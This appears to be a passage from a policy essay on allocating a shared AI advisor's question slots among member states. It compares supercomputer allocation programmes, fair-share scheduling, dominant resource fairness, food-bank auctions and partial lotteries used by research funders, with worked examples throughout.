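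Shares are hard to set because contributions are often not money, as with Europe's instruments and launch for the Webb telescope, and there is no obvious way to convert a data centre into a number of questions. A state that supplied scarce chips could demand a large share when the owners signed the treaty and keep it long after chips had become cheap. In the example, the largest contributor would get eight times as many slots as the smallest, regardless of need.

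Shares usually change when a new partner brings something the others want. The Joint ALMA Office's *ALMA Project Plan* (2004) describes ALMA as an equal partnership between Europe and North America. By 2020 East Asia had a quarter of the partners' time, and the two founders had given up part of their shares to provide it. Demand alone has not had this effect. European astronomers now request more than ten hours for every hour available to them, but Europe's share is still 33.75 per cent.

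Intelsat avoided this rigidity by linking its members' investment shares to their use of the satellites. For a shared advisor, that rule would let the states that could afford the most questions gain ever larger shares. The owners could instead agree on a formula and reapply it at fixed intervals, say every five years. If they divided half of the slots equally and half by contribution, the smallest contributor in the example would get 350 of the 2,800 slots and the largest 840. The largest contributor would probably resist, and it would have the most power to do so when the treaty was first negotiated.

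A small member might also have more slots than good questions. This hardly arises at ALMA, where even Chile's astronomers ask for more than five times the hours they can have. But a government with few scientists might struggle to write 140 questions a year that needed the advisor, and could waste slots that another member badly wanted. The owners would have to decide whether it could save or trade its unused slots, or whether they would go to the common pool.

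## Awards and running accounts at supercomputing centres

Supercomputing centres first award users hours and then run a queue, so users can decide when to use their hours. The centres also have to decide what happens to unused hours. A shared advisor would need similar rules, because governments can't predict a year ahead which questions they will most want answered.

### Competition, government priorities and the director

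The US Department of Energy owns Frontier, in Tennessee, and Aurora, in Illinois, two of the world's fastest supercomputers. According to *2027 INCITE Proposal Writing Webinar* (Berrill, Bykov and Ghadar, 2026), up to 60 per cent of the machines' time goes to INCITE, an open scientific competition. Another 30 per cent goes to ALCC, a programme for work that serves the department's or the country's priorities, and the centres' directors award the last 10 per cent.

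Researchers anywhere in the world can apply to INCITE, regardless of who funds them. They must show that their research matters and that they could not do it on a smaller machine. For 2026, 109 outside experts judged the science, while the centres' staff checked that each team's software was ready. Researchers asked for 82 million node-hours on Frontier and got 37 million, an oversubscription of about 2.2:1. The ratio was 1.8:1 on Aurora, and about 12.5:1 for the Webb telescope in Cycle 5. One likely reason INCITE's ratios are lower is that a team needs software that runs well on thousands of processors to have any chance of winning time.

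The experts rated 88 per cent of the 142 proposals, or about 125, meritorious, but only 75 won time. A committee made up mostly of the centres' managers chose the winners. It can award less time than a team requested, using the team's list of milestones to decide what to cut. Awards are still large. OLCF (2026), the centre that runs Frontier, lists an award of 1.1 million node-hours to a company studying a fusion power plant. Teams that lose can appeal if the committee made a procedural mistake, but not because they disagree about the science.

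INCITE commits 10 per cent of its time to researchers less than ten years past their doctorate who have not led an INCITE project before. In 2026 they won 16 per cent, although the panels had instructions to judge them on merit alone. The guarantee may therefore have made little difference, much like Europe's minimum share on Webb. Established teams still had an advantage, as INCITE accepted 19 of 20 renewal requests but only 46 per cent of new proposals.

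ALCC gives the government more control. Outside experts review the proposals, but a group of the department's managers selects the winners, according to DOE Office of Science's *Call for Proposals*. The managers consider national priorities as well as research quality. In 2025 the programme awarded over 38 million node-hours to 56 projects, the Department of Energy (2025) announced. The government controls a much larger share of the time at NERSC, the department's computing centre in California. The department's programme managers allocate 80 per cent of it, and ALCC and the director allocate 10 per cent each, according to NERSC's *Allocations Overview and Eligibility*.

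The owners of a shared advisor could divide their common pool the way Frontier's time is divided. Of the 1,200 slots in the running example, 720 would go to open competition, 360 to priorities the owners set together and 120 to the director. One government decides what counts as a priority at the Department of Energy, whereas the advisor's five governments would have to agree, and a strong member might present its own concerns as everyone's. It could also try to enlarge the share it found easiest to influence. ALCC's share has never been entirely fixed. In 2009 a single official could set it anywhere from 5 to 30 per cent, according to a presentation by the DOE Office of Science (2009), and the current range is 10 to 30. Owners who feared such a change could write the percentages into their treaty.

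Applicants to both programmes wait months between the proposal deadline and the start of an award. INCITE proposals for 2027 were due on 15 June 2026, and the awards begin on 1 February 2027. ALCC proposals are due in January and the awards start in July, about five months later.

### Taking back unused hours

ALCC recently began taking back some of its slower users' unused hours. The DOE Office of Science's *Allocation Reduction Information* sets two dates for this, 1 November 2026 and 1 March 2027, four and eight months into the award year. In November, projects that had used less than 10 per cent of their hours lost a quarter of the remainder, and those that had used between 10 and 25 per cent lost 15 per cent of it. In March, projects that have used less than 25 per cent will lose half of the remainder, and those that have used between 25 and 50 per cent will lose a quarter of it. The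 department can grant exemptions, and it gives the reclaimed hours to other projects.

The steps between these bands give projects a reason to waste computing time. Suppose a team had used 240,000 hours of a million node-hour award, or 24 per cent, just before the November date. It would lose 114,000 hours, but if it ran another 10,000 hours of anything, it would reach 25 per cent and lose nothing. A sliding scale would avoid this, because each extra hour of use would change the penalty only slightly.

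Members of a shared advisor would face the same temptation. In the running example, the smallest member has 140 slots a year. If it had asked only 21 questions in the first four months, ALCC's rule would move 18 of its remaining 119 slots to the common pool. This would help members that had run short, but the smallest member might ask pointless questions in the third month to protect its slots. Losing slots would also hurt the member if it had been saving them for a drought later in the year. Exempting members with definite plans would help, although a member might have to reveal its plan to qualify.

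### Light review for small awards

ACCESS, a programme of the US National Science Foundation, allocates time on computers at universities and research centres around the country. Users apply at one of four levels, described in ACCESS's *Project Types*.

| Level | Maximum award | What the user writes | Review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explore | 400,000 credits | A short overview | Check of eligibility and suitability |
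| Discover | 1,500,000 credits | One page | Check of eligibility and suitability |
| Accelerate | 3,000,000 credits | Up to three pages | Panel judges merit |
| Maximize | Set for each machine | Up to ten pages | Panel judges merit |

Users can apply for the first three levels at any time, but ACCESS takes Maximize requests only every six months. One credit is worth about an hour on one processor core, or a gigabyte of storage. Users exchange credits for time on particular machines at fixed rates, so they don't have to know in advance which machine will suit them. ACCESS's *Credit Exchange and Calculator* explains that users get half their credits at the start and half after they submit a progress report. The credits for any one research grant may not exceed the Accelerate limit over the life of the grant, so a researcher can't avoid full review by submitting a series of small requests.

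Under fixed exchange rates, time on a machine requires the same number of credits even when the machine becomes popular, so more people want time than can have it. The centre that owns the machine may then refuse an exchange because it is too busy, even if the user has plenty of credits.

A shared advisor could copy the levels only if the small requests were very small. Suppose half of the 14,400 requests in the running example asked for a quarter of a slot, and the operator checked only whether they were eligible. Reviewers would save 24,000 hours a year, but the 7,200 small requests would use 1,800 slots, more than the whole common pool. If each asked for a fiftieth of a slot, with 3.2 hours of checking, they would use only 144 slots. A fiftieth of a slot might be enough to find out whether a question was worth a full one. INCITE's applicants use directors' time in a similar way, to test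 their software before they submit a large proposal.

### A common pool and national shares in Europe

EuroHPC, an EU body with 37 participating states, buys supercomputers together with the countries that host them. Under its 2021 founding regulation, the EU's share of the time on each machine is proportional to what it pays towards the cost, up to 50 per cent on the largest machines and 35 per cent on mid-range ones. The rest goes to the host country, or to a group of host countries, which divide it among themselves.

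The EU's share is a common pool open to researchers in any member state and some associated countries, including those in the host country. A country that pays half the cost of a large machine can therefore use half the time as it likes and still compete for the other half, while a country that has helped pay for none has access only to the pool.

The EuroHPC regulation sets no national quotas within the pool. EuroHPC's board monitors how much time each country's users get, and if some fall behind, it can propose extra support to raise their skills. Unlike ALMA's shares, which can displace highly ranked requests, this support displaces none, but a country with few experts could wait years to benefit. A shared advisor might need both guaranteed shares and training, since even good training would come too late for a member facing an immediate crisis.

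Parts of the pool have particular purposes. EuroHPC JU's *AI Factories Access Policy* (2025) sets aside up to 30 per cent of the EU's time for AI work in industry and up to 25 per cent for AI in science. Commercial users pay market prices and, under the 2021 regulation, can have no more than 20 per cent. The board can also give time to projects it considers strategic. EuroHPC JU's *Decision of the Governing Board of the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking No 65/2024* (2024) selected Destination Earth, which is building a digital model of the planet, for 2025 and 2026. The board chose the project again in November 2026 for the next two years, according to a list of decisions from EuroHPC JU. A project may be hard to remove once it has strategic status, so the owners of a shared advisor might want such awards to end automatically.

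Larger requests take longer to decide. Decisions take two weeks for small test projects and about a month for AI for science, according to EuroHPC JU's *AI Factories/AI Gigafactories* (2026), but six months for the largest projects. IT4Innovations' *How to Access European Supercomputers in 2026* lists 4 May and 19 October as the year's deadlines for the largest class, so a team that missed the May deadline by a day might not get a decision until the following April. EuroHPC handles applications for small and medium industrial AI projects in the order they arrive, without ranking them. This is fast, but if states shared an advisory AI this way, it would favour the ministry with the most staff ready to apply.

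The EU plans AI "gigafactories", each with more than 100,000 advanced processors, and may get time on them without owning them. A draft law described by the Council of the European Union (2025) would let the EU contribute by agreeing in advance to buy access time worth up to 17 per cent of the cost of the computing equipment. Several states could likewise agree in advance to buy questions to a company's AI and divide them among themselves, though the company would keep control of the model.

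### Rationing AI computing in the United States

The National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR) rations computing for AI research. The National Science Foundation launched it as a pilot in January 2024 with other federal agencies and a group of companies. Academic researchers often cannot afford the processors that AI companies use, and NAIRR gives some of these researchers free time on public supercomputers and commercial cloud services. Reviewers generally decide within a month, according to *Allocations*, published by the Pittsburgh Supercomputing Center (PSC), which takes part in NAIRR.

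NAIRR has also rationed access to AI models. At the launch, the Foundation's list of contributions included up to $1 million in credits from OpenAI for research on AI safety and related subjects, and access to Anthropic's Claude for ten researchers working on climate change. These donors chose the subjects in advance. The Foundation's first call for proposals also had a chosen subject, making AI safe and trustworthy, on which it concentrated before the Foundation widened the range.

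If members of a shared advisor contributed different things, such as chips, electricity or checkers, each might similarly want to reserve its contribution for subjects it cared about. Allowing this would make it easier to persuade states to contribute. But every question needs both computing and checking, so a member that controlled the only checkers who understood epidemics could effectively decide which epidemic questions the advisor took.

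### Whose job runs next

A team's account limits how much computing time it can use in a year. When the machine is busy, many centres use fair-share scheduling to decide whose jobs run first.

The scheduling program Slurm, which runs on many of the world's largest supercomputers, has a classic version of the rule:

*F* = 2^(−*U*/*S*).

Here *S* is the share of the machine a user is entitled to, and *U* is the user's share of all recent use. *F* lies between 0 and 1, and a higher value moves the user's jobs up the queue. Someone who has used exactly their share has an *F* of 0.5.

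A user entitled to a quarter of the machine has *S* = 0.25. If this user accounts for half of recent use, *U* = 0.5 and *F* = 2^(−2) = 0.25. If the user accounts for an eighth, *U* = 0.125 and *F* = 2^(−0.5), or about 0.71. Most centres combine *F* with other factors, such as the job's size and how long it has waited.

Slurm counts old use less than new use. With its default half-life of seven days, an hour used a week ago counts as half an hour, and one used two weeks ago counts as a quarter. Suppose the heavy user in the example stops running jobs while everyone else keeps the machine equally busy. After a week, *U* falls from 0.5 to 0.25 and *F* rises to 0.5. After two weeks, *U* falls to 0.125 and *F* rises to 0.71.

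A shared advisor could take questions all year and use the same formula to order them. If the member with a 40 per cent share had accounted for 60 per cent of recent use, its *F* would be about 0.35. A member with a 5 per cent share that had accounted for 2 per cent of recent use would have an *F* of about 0.76, so its next question would go first without anyone having to compare the two questions. If the smaller member had nothing to ask, the larger one could use the advisor instead of leaving it idle.

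The owners would have to choose the half-life carefully. Suppose the member with the 5 per cent share has an epidemic and makes 30 per cent of all recent use, which reduces its *F* to about 0.02. With a half-life of a week, *F* would recover to 0.94 after six quiet weeks. With a half-life of six months, it would be only 0.125 after six quiet months, and the country would be near the back of the queue if a flood came. A short half-life lets a member regain priority soon after an emergency, but it also lets a strong member ask a great deal every few weeks and regain its priority each time.

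Fair-share scheduling is harder to exploit than a first-come queue, because a member that floods the system with questions lowers its own priority. But a user may gain by running jobs under several accounts. Slurm's newer default method, Fair Tree, compares whole accounts before it compares the users inside them. If each state had one account, a ministry in a state that had used more than its share could not rank ahead of a ministry in a state that had used less than its share.

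Priority also has a limited effect, because a user at the front of the queue usually has to wait for someone else's job to finish. With the advisory AI, that wait could be long, since one question might occupy its checkers for weeks.

### Sharing computing and checkers together

Fair-share scheduling works best when there is one main resource to count. A question to the advisor would use both computing and human checking, in proportions that vary with the subject. *Dominant Resource Fairness* (Ghodsi, Zaharia and colleagues, 2011) proposes a rule for a similar problem in data centres.

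In their example, two users, A and B, share 9 processors and 18 gigabytes of memory. Each of A's tasks needs 1 processor and 4 gigabytes, which is 1/9 of the processors and 2/9 of the memory. Each of B's tasks needs 3 processors and 1 gigabyte, which is 3/9 of the processors and 1/18 of the memory. A user's *dominant resource* is the one its tasks need the largest fraction of, so A's is memory and B's is processors.

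The rule gives both users the same share of their dominant resource and makes this share as large as possible. If A runs *x* tasks and B runs *y*, then

2*x*/9 = *y*/3,

subject to *x* + 3*y* ≤ 9 for the processors and 4*x* + *y* ≤ 18 for the memory. The solution is *x* = 3 and *y* = 2. A gets 3 processors and 12 gigabytes, B gets 6 processors and 2 gigabytes, and each has two-thirds of its dominant resource. The processors are all in use, and 4 gigabytes of memory are left over.

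Ghodsi and colleagues prove four main guarantees. Each user does at least as well as it would with an equal slice of everything. No user would prefer another's bundle. Giving one user more always means giving another less. And the rule is strategy-proof, meaning that no user can gain by misstating its needs. For example, if A claimed to need 2 processors per task instead of 1, it could run only 2.25 tasks instead of 3. If it claimed to need 2 gigabytes instead of 4, it would also get enough for only 2.25.

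These guarantees assume that tasks are divisible and that each user needs the resources in fixed proportions, so that extra memory is useless without extra processors. Parkes, Procaccia and Shah (2015), in *Beyond Dominant Resource Fairness*, found that some of the guarantees conflict when users can run only whole tasks. In the simplest case, two users compete for room for one task, and whoever is left out will envy the other.

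Even under the original assumptions, the rule lacks one attractive property, because adding equipment can leave a user worse off. If the data centre doubles its memory to 36 gigabytes, each of A's tasks needs 1/9 of each resource. The rule then gives A 4.5 tasks and cuts B from 2 to 1.5.

Suppose two members have equal rights to the hypothetical advisor, with its $200 million of computing and 640,000 hours of checking a year. The first asks for new materials, and each question needs $100,000 of computing and 160 hours of checking. The second asks about public health, and each question needs $10,000 of computing and 320 hours of checking. If they split both resources in half, each can ask 1,000 questions, which leaves the first with 160,000 unused hours of checking and the second with $90 million of unused computing. Under the dominant-resource rule, each could ask 1,333 questions. The rule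 would work less well with the fixed question slots used in the running example, so the owners would have to give each member an account with separate balances for computing and checking.

Both assumptions would hold only partly. The fact that questions can't be divided would matter little when members ask more than a thousand each, but the proportions of computing and checking would not be fixed. A member could ask for a formal mathematical proof with its answer, which would take more computing but let a machine do some of the checking. It would also be hard to know how much checking an answer needed until someone had started. The operator could correct the accounts afterwards, so that a member would gain little from a false estimate. Strategy-proofness here covers only what a question needs. The rule takes no account of importance, so it treats a trivial question and a vital one the same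 if they have the same needs.

### Bidding for food

If members could bid for slots, they would have a reason to bid more for the questions that mattered most to them. Feeding America, a charity that distributes donated food to about 200 food banks, has used a bidding system since 2005. Canice Prendergast, a University of Chicago economist who helped design it, describes it in *How Food Banks Use Markets to Feed the Poor* (2017).

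Before then, Feeding America offered each truckload to the food bank at the top of a list based on need and on how much food each had recently received. Head office didn't know what the food banks already had, so one with plenty of potatoes might be offered more. A food bank that refused a load could lose its place on the list.

Under the new system, food banks bid in a currency called shares, which has no use outside the auctions. Those that serve more poor people get more shares. There are two rounds of sealed bids each weekday, and the highest bidder wins and pays what it bid. Feeding America then redistributes the shares spent that day among all the food banks, again according to need. Food banks can save shares for later. Prices can be negative for food that nobody wants, so that a food bank earns shares by taking it.

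The designers worried that small food banks might have no one with time to follow the auctions, so they let these food banks borrow shares, bid jointly for a truckload, or ask a Feeding America employee to bid for them.

In *The Allocation of Food to Food Banks* (2022), Prendergast found that food banks chose very different food from what they had received under the old system. Small food banks obtained 72 per cent more pounds of food per client than large ones, with little loss of nutrition. He estimates that the new allocation raised the value of the food by 21 per cent, using a model that infers food banks' preferences from their bids. No group of food banks stayed on the old system for comparison. The large change in what food banks chose is stronger evidence that head office had misjudged what they wanted.

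Food banks that already had many local donors could use their shares on scarce items such as cereal, while poorer ones bid for large amounts of food that took few shares. Question slots would all be alike, so members could not specialise in this way. They would gain mainly by choosing when to spend. A member could pass up weeks when slots went for low bids, or bid for extra slots while others had little to ask. Bidding would also protect secrets better than a committee, because rivals would see only that someone wanted a slot, though a screener would still have to read the question.

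### Trading on the way to Saturn

NASA's Cassini spacecraft, launched towards Saturn in 1997, carried instruments from many scientific teams. During development, the teams had to share limited weight, electrical power, data transmission and money. On earlier missions, a team whose instrument grew too heavy or expensive usually asked the managers for a larger allowance, which gave every team a reason to understate its needs at first and plead for more later.

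Randii Wessen and David Porter describe a different approach in *Market-Based Approaches for Controlling Space Mission Costs* (1998). The project gave each team a fixed allowance of each resource, which the teams could then trade through a computer system. A team with a light instrument and a tight budget might offer a few kilograms of its mass allowance for money this year. Another might lend part of this year's money in return for more next year. The system could combine offers from several teams into one deal when no two teams each had exactly what the other wanted.

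The teams made about 30 trades, most of them exchanges of weight and money. The cost of the instruments grew by less than 1 per cent during development, and their total weight fell by 7 per cent. Overruns had been common on earlier missions, so this was a good result. It is hard to tell how much of it came from trading, because the fixed allowances alone gave teams a strong reason to economise, and there was no mission with fixed allowances but no market to compare with Cassini.

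Members of a shared advisor could trade computing time for hours of checking in the same way, or slots this month for slots next year. A small member could also trade away slots it couldn't use. But the food banks shared a charitable purpose, and Cassini's teams all needed the spacecraft to work. States might refuse a useful trade just to keep a rival from getting an answer.

### When one bidder is much stronger

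Suppose the advisor's owners auction the common pool's 1,200 slots, 100 each month. They issue 1,000 tokens a month in proportion to contributions, so the five members get 400, 250, 200, 100 and 50. If everyone spends all their tokens, a slot goes for about 10. The smallest member can get about five slots at that rate, or it can bid 30 on one it badly needs and probably win. The largest could outbid it for any single slot, but would then have fewer tokens for its own questions.

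Saving tokens is more dangerous. If the largest member buys nothing for five months, it will have 2,400 tokens in the sixth. If the other four have been spending theirs, they will have 600 between them. The price will rise to about 30 tokens, and the largest member can take 80 of the 100 slots. It gives up 200 slots over the five months to gain an extra 40 in the sixth, but a state might think this worthwhile if it expected a crisis and wanted to deny its rivals answers during it. If no member could hold more than two months' tokens, the largest could take at most about 57 slots. Fair-share scheduling needs no such cap, because *F* cannot rise above 1 however long a member waits.

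The basis for allocating tokens matters even more. Feeding America's system favoured small food banks partly because it allocated its currency by need and nobody could buy it with money. If the owners allocated tokens in proportion to contributions, the largest member would still have eight times as many as the smallest. Letting members buy tokens might widen the gap further. The owners could ban such sales, but they would struggle to stop a strong member from offering aid or a trade deal in return for a few winning bids.

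A member with more staff would have an advantage even if every member had the same number of tokens. When winners pay what they bid, the best strategy is to guess the others' bids and offer slightly more. A government with a team of economists would guess better than one with a single official handling the bidding. The owners could reduce this advantage by charging every winner the highest losing bid. A member that wanted only one slot could then safely bid what the slot was worth to it, but one that wanted several could still gain by bidding for fewer, since this would lower the price of the rest.

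Feeding America also lets one of its employees bid for small food banks, but this remedy would be harder to copy. An employee of the advisor's operator would learn which questions a small country considered urgent, and might come from a rival country. Several small members could instead hire a bidding agent together, though they would be competing with one another for the same slots.

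## Lotteries among good requests

An auction favours members who have many tokens or bid well, whereas winning a lottery takes no skill. In a partial lottery, reviewers first remove the weak requests and sometimes accept a few outstanding ones. A random draw then decides among the requests that are good enough but too close to rank. Research funders have awarded grants this way since 2013.

### What a draw can improve

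Suppose a panel can pick the better of two nearly equal requests 55 times in 100. A coin toss would pick it 50 times, so the worse request would win five more times in 100, and little would be lost each time because the two are so close. Hiring enough reviewers to do better would be expensive, because reliably detecting small differences could take 100 or more per request, according to Heyard, Ott and colleagues (2021) in *Rethinking the Funding Line at the Swiss National Science Foundation*.

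Goldberg, Fanti and Shah (2025) prove in *A Principled Approach to Randomized Selection under Uncertainty* that if a funder knows exactly how its reviewers' errors behave, some fixed rule always does at least as well on average as any lottery. They argue for lotteries because funders rarely know this. A funder that chooses two of four indistinguishable requests itself may miss both of the best two, whereas drawing two at random will select one of the best two on average, whatever the true order.

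A draw also avoids arguments about close cases. If three reviewers instead of five could decide whether a request to the shared advisor was good enough to enter the draw, reviewing time in the running example would fall from 48,000 hours to 28,800.

Lobbying can't influence a random draw, either. DORA's *Insights on Partial Randomization in Research Funding* (2025) recounts that Athens chose officials by lot to prevent bribery, and that Venice used lots in electing its doges to limit the power of wealthy clans. A draw would also give members of a shared advisor less reason to mark down individual rivals. If 3,600 requests were in a draw for 1,200 slots, removing one would raise the chance of each of the others from 33.33 to 33.34 per cent. But removing 360 would raise it to 37 per cent. A government with 720 requests in the draw could then expect 267 slots instead of 240, so it would still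 have reason to lobby the people who decide which requests enter.

The members would also have to trust the draw. The Swiss National Science Foundation draws from a glass jar in public. Member states could each submit a number in a sealed envelope, then open all the envelopes and use the sum to pick the winners. As long as one member chose its number at random and kept it secret until then, nobody could fix the result.

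### How research funders use lotteries

The Health Research Council of New Zealand was the first major government funder to award research grants by lottery. Its Explorer Grants, of up to NZ$150,000, support unusual ideas at an early stage and account for about 2 per cent of its spending. Under the council's *2026 Explorer Grant Application Guidelines* (2025), three reviewers who do not know the applicants' names decide whether each idea meets the criteria, without scoring or ranking it. The council then puts all applications with majority support in random order and offers grants down the list until the money runs out.

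From 2013 to 2019 the council received 394 applications. Reviewers rejected 308, and 56 of the remaining 86 won grants (Liu, Choy and colleagues, 2020, *The acceptability of using a lottery to allocate research funding*). About nine in ten unsuccessful applications were thus rejected by reviewers before the lottery. In a survey, 63 per cent of applicants found the lottery acceptable for these grants, but only 40 per cent supported it for other kinds of grant. Only 39 per cent of those invited replied, and winners were more likely to reply and to approve.

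Germany's Volkswagen Foundation used a draw for about half the awards in a programme for risky research. From 2017, staff shortlisted 80 to 120 applications in each round, and a jury chose the best 15 to 20. The foundation then drew the same number from all the applications the jury considered fundable, including those it had already chosen. Knoke reports in *Everyone is equal in the lottery drum* that women won one grant in six before the change and one in four afterwards. Early-career researchers did better under the draw, and more of them are women.

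Sixty per cent of the jury-selected projects led to publications, as did the same share of those chosen by lottery. This is encouraging but rough evidence that the lottery did not lower quality. The whole programme made only 183 grants, some before the lottery began, and the jury's favourites were also entered in the lottery, which would make the two groups more alike.

The British Academy, the UK's national academy for the humanities and social sciences, has used a draw since 2022 to award all its Small Research Grants, which are worth up to £10,000. About 60 per cent of applications pass a quality check by the academy's Fellows and enter the draw. Applications rose by 32 per cent in the first year, according to the academy's *‘Promising’ results from first year of innovative grant awarding trial* (2023). The academy's *Partial randomisation trial extended after diversity of applicants and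 award holders increases* (2025) reports that by 2025 a single round attracted more than 1,100 applications, compared with about 600 before the change.

Some of this growth might have happened anyway. In *Did the switch to using partial randomisation at The British Academy change…*, Thomas, Barnett and Emond (2025) compared the scheme with two others at the academy and estimated that the switch brought in about 500 extra applicants a year. The scheme has two rounds a year, so the raw figures for the latest round suggest an annual increase of roughly twice that.

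The mix of applicants changed too. Before the switch, Asian and British Asian researchers submitted 13 per cent of applications and won 11 per cent of awards. Afterwards, they submitted 19 per cent and won 17 per cent. The gap between applications and awards stayed at two percentage points, so the main change was in who applied. The academy's chief executive, Hetan Shah, said that people who had previously ruled themselves out had started applying, according to Times Higher Education's *Grants awarded by lottery popular with minority, junior scholars* (2025). Everyone in the draw has the same odds, so any remaining gap must come from the quality check or from chance.

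Another German funder, the Foundation for Innovation in Higher Education, holds the draw before the review. In 2024 it received 6,033 short outlines and randomly selected 500 applicants, who could then write full proposals. Reviewers funded 152. Luebber, Krach and colleagues (2025), in *Lottery before peer review is associated with increased female representation*, estimate that the whole process cost 68 per cent less than if applicants had submitted full proposals from the start. About half of the applicants surveyed preferred it, but most thought the conventional method fairer. For a shared advisor, drawing first would keep the losing questions more private, since nobody would read them in full. But at the German odds, a vital question would have only about a one-in-twelve chance of being read in full.

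### Could telescopes use a lottery?

No observatory appears to have awarded telescope time by lottery, though astronomers have discussed it. Patat and Primas (2015), of the European Southern Observatory, called random selection "less easy than you would think" because someone still has to judge whether a proposal makes sense. They suggested letting applicants choose between peer review and a lottery.

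Ten years later Elizabeth Mahony asked colleagues at Australia's national science agency whether its radio telescopes should switch to a lottery. *Should we use lotteries to allocate telescope time?* (Mahony 2025) lists advantages including fairness and less reliance on trivial differences between proposals. The risks include a large increase in applications and deserving projects getting no time. It was unclear whether gambling law or the facility's own legal terms would allow a lottery. The computing programmes described in the previous section choose by merit, government priorities or order of arrival.

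### Deciding who enters

The simplest rule is to put every request above a quality threshold into the draw, but an excellent request can then lose to a barely adequate one. The Swiss National Science Foundation instead uses a draw only for proposals close to the funding line, the point in the ranking where the money runs out.

Heyard and colleagues describe how the method works. A statistical model separates each score into the proposal's quality, the reviewer's usual strictness and random error. It then calculates an expected rank for each proposal *i*:

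*ER*ᵢ = 1 + the sum, over all rivals *k*, of the probability that *k* is at least as good as *i*.

If a proposal has two rivals, one with a 50 per cent chance of being better than it and the other with a 10 per cent chance, its expected rank is 1.6. The model also gives each proposal a range of ranks that has a 50 per cent chance of containing the true one. The funding line is the expected rank of the last proposal the budget would cover. The foundation funds proposals whose whole range is better than the line, rejects those whose whole range is worse, and draws lots among the rest.

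Suppose six health questions compete for three of the shared advisor's slots. All the figures in this table are invented, and its last two columns illustrate a different rule, explained below.

| Question | Expected rank | Range of ranks | Chance under the Swiss rule | Average score (0 to 1) | Chance under a sliding scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.3 | 1–2 | 100% | 0.85 | 100% |
| B | 2.8 | 2–4 | 67% | 0.65 | 70% |
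| C | 3.2 | 2–4 | 67% | 0.60 | 60% |
| D | 3.4 | 2–5 | 67% | 0.55 | 50% |
| E | 4.9 | 4–6 | 0% | 0.40 | 20% |
| F | 5.4 | 5–6 | 0% | 0.25 | 0% |

The line is at 3.2, the expected rank of the third-placed question. A gets a slot outright, E and F are rejected, and B, C and D draw for the other two slots. Strict ranking would have rejected D because its expected rank was 0.2 worse than C's. If a threshold had excluded only F from the draw, A to E would each have had a 60 per cent chance of a slot, with a 30 per cent chance that E won one and A did not.

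Wider ranges leave more awards to the draw. Heyard and colleagues call the 50 per cent figure a political choice, made to keep the draws small. When they applied the method to real fellowship applications from 2020, the panels for medicine and for science and engineering would each have drawn two winners from four proposals. The other three panels would not have needed a draw. For a larger set of 353 project grant proposals, Goldberg and colleagues found that the rule would accept 28 per cent (about 99) outright and put 3.7 per cent (13) into a draw for seven more awards.

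Almost every member of those Swiss panels scored every proposal, which helps keep the ranges narrow. Reviewers of questions to a shared advisor would each see only a small fraction of them and would probably disagree more, so the lottery would have to decide a larger share of the questions.

Under the Swiss rule, a small change in one review can greatly change an applicant's chance. If one reviewer's higher score widened E's range to 3–6, E would enter the draw and its chance would rise from zero to 50 per cent, while B, C and D would each fall from 67 to 50 per cent. In *Smooth Partial Lotteries for Stable Randomized Selection*, Goldberg, Fanti and Shah (2026) found similar jumps in real data, where changing one review by one point could move an applicant's chance by more than 30 percentage points.

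They propose a sliding scale instead. If *u* is a request's average score, its chance of success is

*p* = *wu* + *b*,

with anything below 0 counted as 0 and anything above 1 counted as 1. The funder chooses the slope *w*, and *b* is then whatever makes the chances add up to the number of awards. A steep slope comes close to strict ranking, and a flat one gives everyone nearly the same chance. In the table, *w* is 2 and *b* is −0.6, so B's chance is 2 × 0.65 − 0.6 = 0.7. If E's average score rose from 0.40 to 0.44, its chance would rise only from 20 to 26 per cent, and B, C and D would each lose two points.

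The sliding scale treats differences between scores as meaningful, which may be wrong if reviewers use the scale in different ways. The method in the 2025 paper uses only ranges of quality. It sets each request's chance of winning so that as many of the best requests as possible would be expected to win if the true order were the least favourable one the ranges allow. It never lets a request win if a clearly better one has lost. On the Swiss project grants, it accepted outright and entered into the draw almost the same proportions of requests as the Swiss rule, so the choice of method might matter little when reviewers mostly agree.

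### Objections to drawing lots

Critics at a Volkswagen Foundation conference in 2022 argued that funding would become arbitrary without a decision on scientific quality. A partial lottery still leaves most of that decision to reviewers, as New Zealand's figures show. But it lets them avoid hard choices, and losing a draw would not show a member of a shared advisor how to improve its question. Still, Shah says losing applicants like being able to tell their universities that they passed the quality test. A government might similarly find it easier to tell its parliament that it had been unlucky than that experts from rival states had turned it down.

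The owners could also let politics influence the outcome after the draw. New Zealand's council makes the final funding decisions itself and takes government priorities into account. If the advisor's owners kept a similar power, a powerful member could lobby them to overturn the result.

Another worry is that applicants will send in many careless requests, like people buying extra lottery tickets. New Zealand's experience suggests that a quality check discourages carelessness, since 75 per cent of applicants surveyed said the draw made no difference to how long they spent on their application. It does less to limit numbers. If requests to the advisor rose by 70 per cent, as applications to the British Academy did, and the same proportion entered the draw, 6,120 would compete for 1,200 slots and the chance of winning would fall from 33 to 20 per cent. Funders therefore restrict entries. New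 Zealand allows one application per lead researcher, and people with a current Small Research Grant may not apply for another, according to the British Academy's *Small Research Grants FAQs 2025 2026* (2025). (A later section covers such limits.)

The most serious objection is that an important question may lose. With a one-in-three chance each time, a question would lose three draws in a row about 30 per cent of the time. Giving it an extra ticket after each loss would help, but not if the member needed the answer soon. Mahony mentions "golden tickets", which guarantee success to a small fraction of applications. The owners could give each member one or two a year to use on any permitted question. A member that wasted its tickets would mainly hurt itself, so it would have a reason to save them for important questions.

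### How many tickets each member should have

So far every request in the draw has had one ticket. If five members each had 60 requests in it, each would have a 20 per cent chance of winning the first slot. But if the largest member split each of its questions into two that were still good enough to enter, it would have 120 of the 360 tickets and a 33 per cent chance. Each half would also get a full slot's computing and checking, so the member would get deeper answers.

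The owners could instead draw a member's name for each slot and let the winner choose which of its approved questions to ask. A member would then gain nothing by splitting its questions, but if one of five states managed to join as two members, it would have two of the six tickets. Over 100 slots, each of five members would win 20 on average and usually between 16 and 24, so the owners might as well give each a fixed share.

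They could also weight the tickets by contribution. The table shows the largest member's chance of winning the first slot if it pays 40 per cent of the costs. In the last column, that member has split into two, each with half its contribution and half its 60 requests.

| Rule | Honest entry | Splits each question in two | Joins as two members |
|---|---|---|---|
| One ticket per request | 20% | 33% | 20% |
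| One ticket per member | 20% | 20% | 33% |
| Tickets by contribution, held by the member | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| Tickets by contribution, attached to every request | 40% | 57% | 25% |

The last rule most encourages members to split their questions, because each extra question from the largest member brings eight times as many tickets as one from the smallest, which pays 5 per cent. If each member instead holds a fixed number of tickets, however many questions it has, neither kind of splitting helps.

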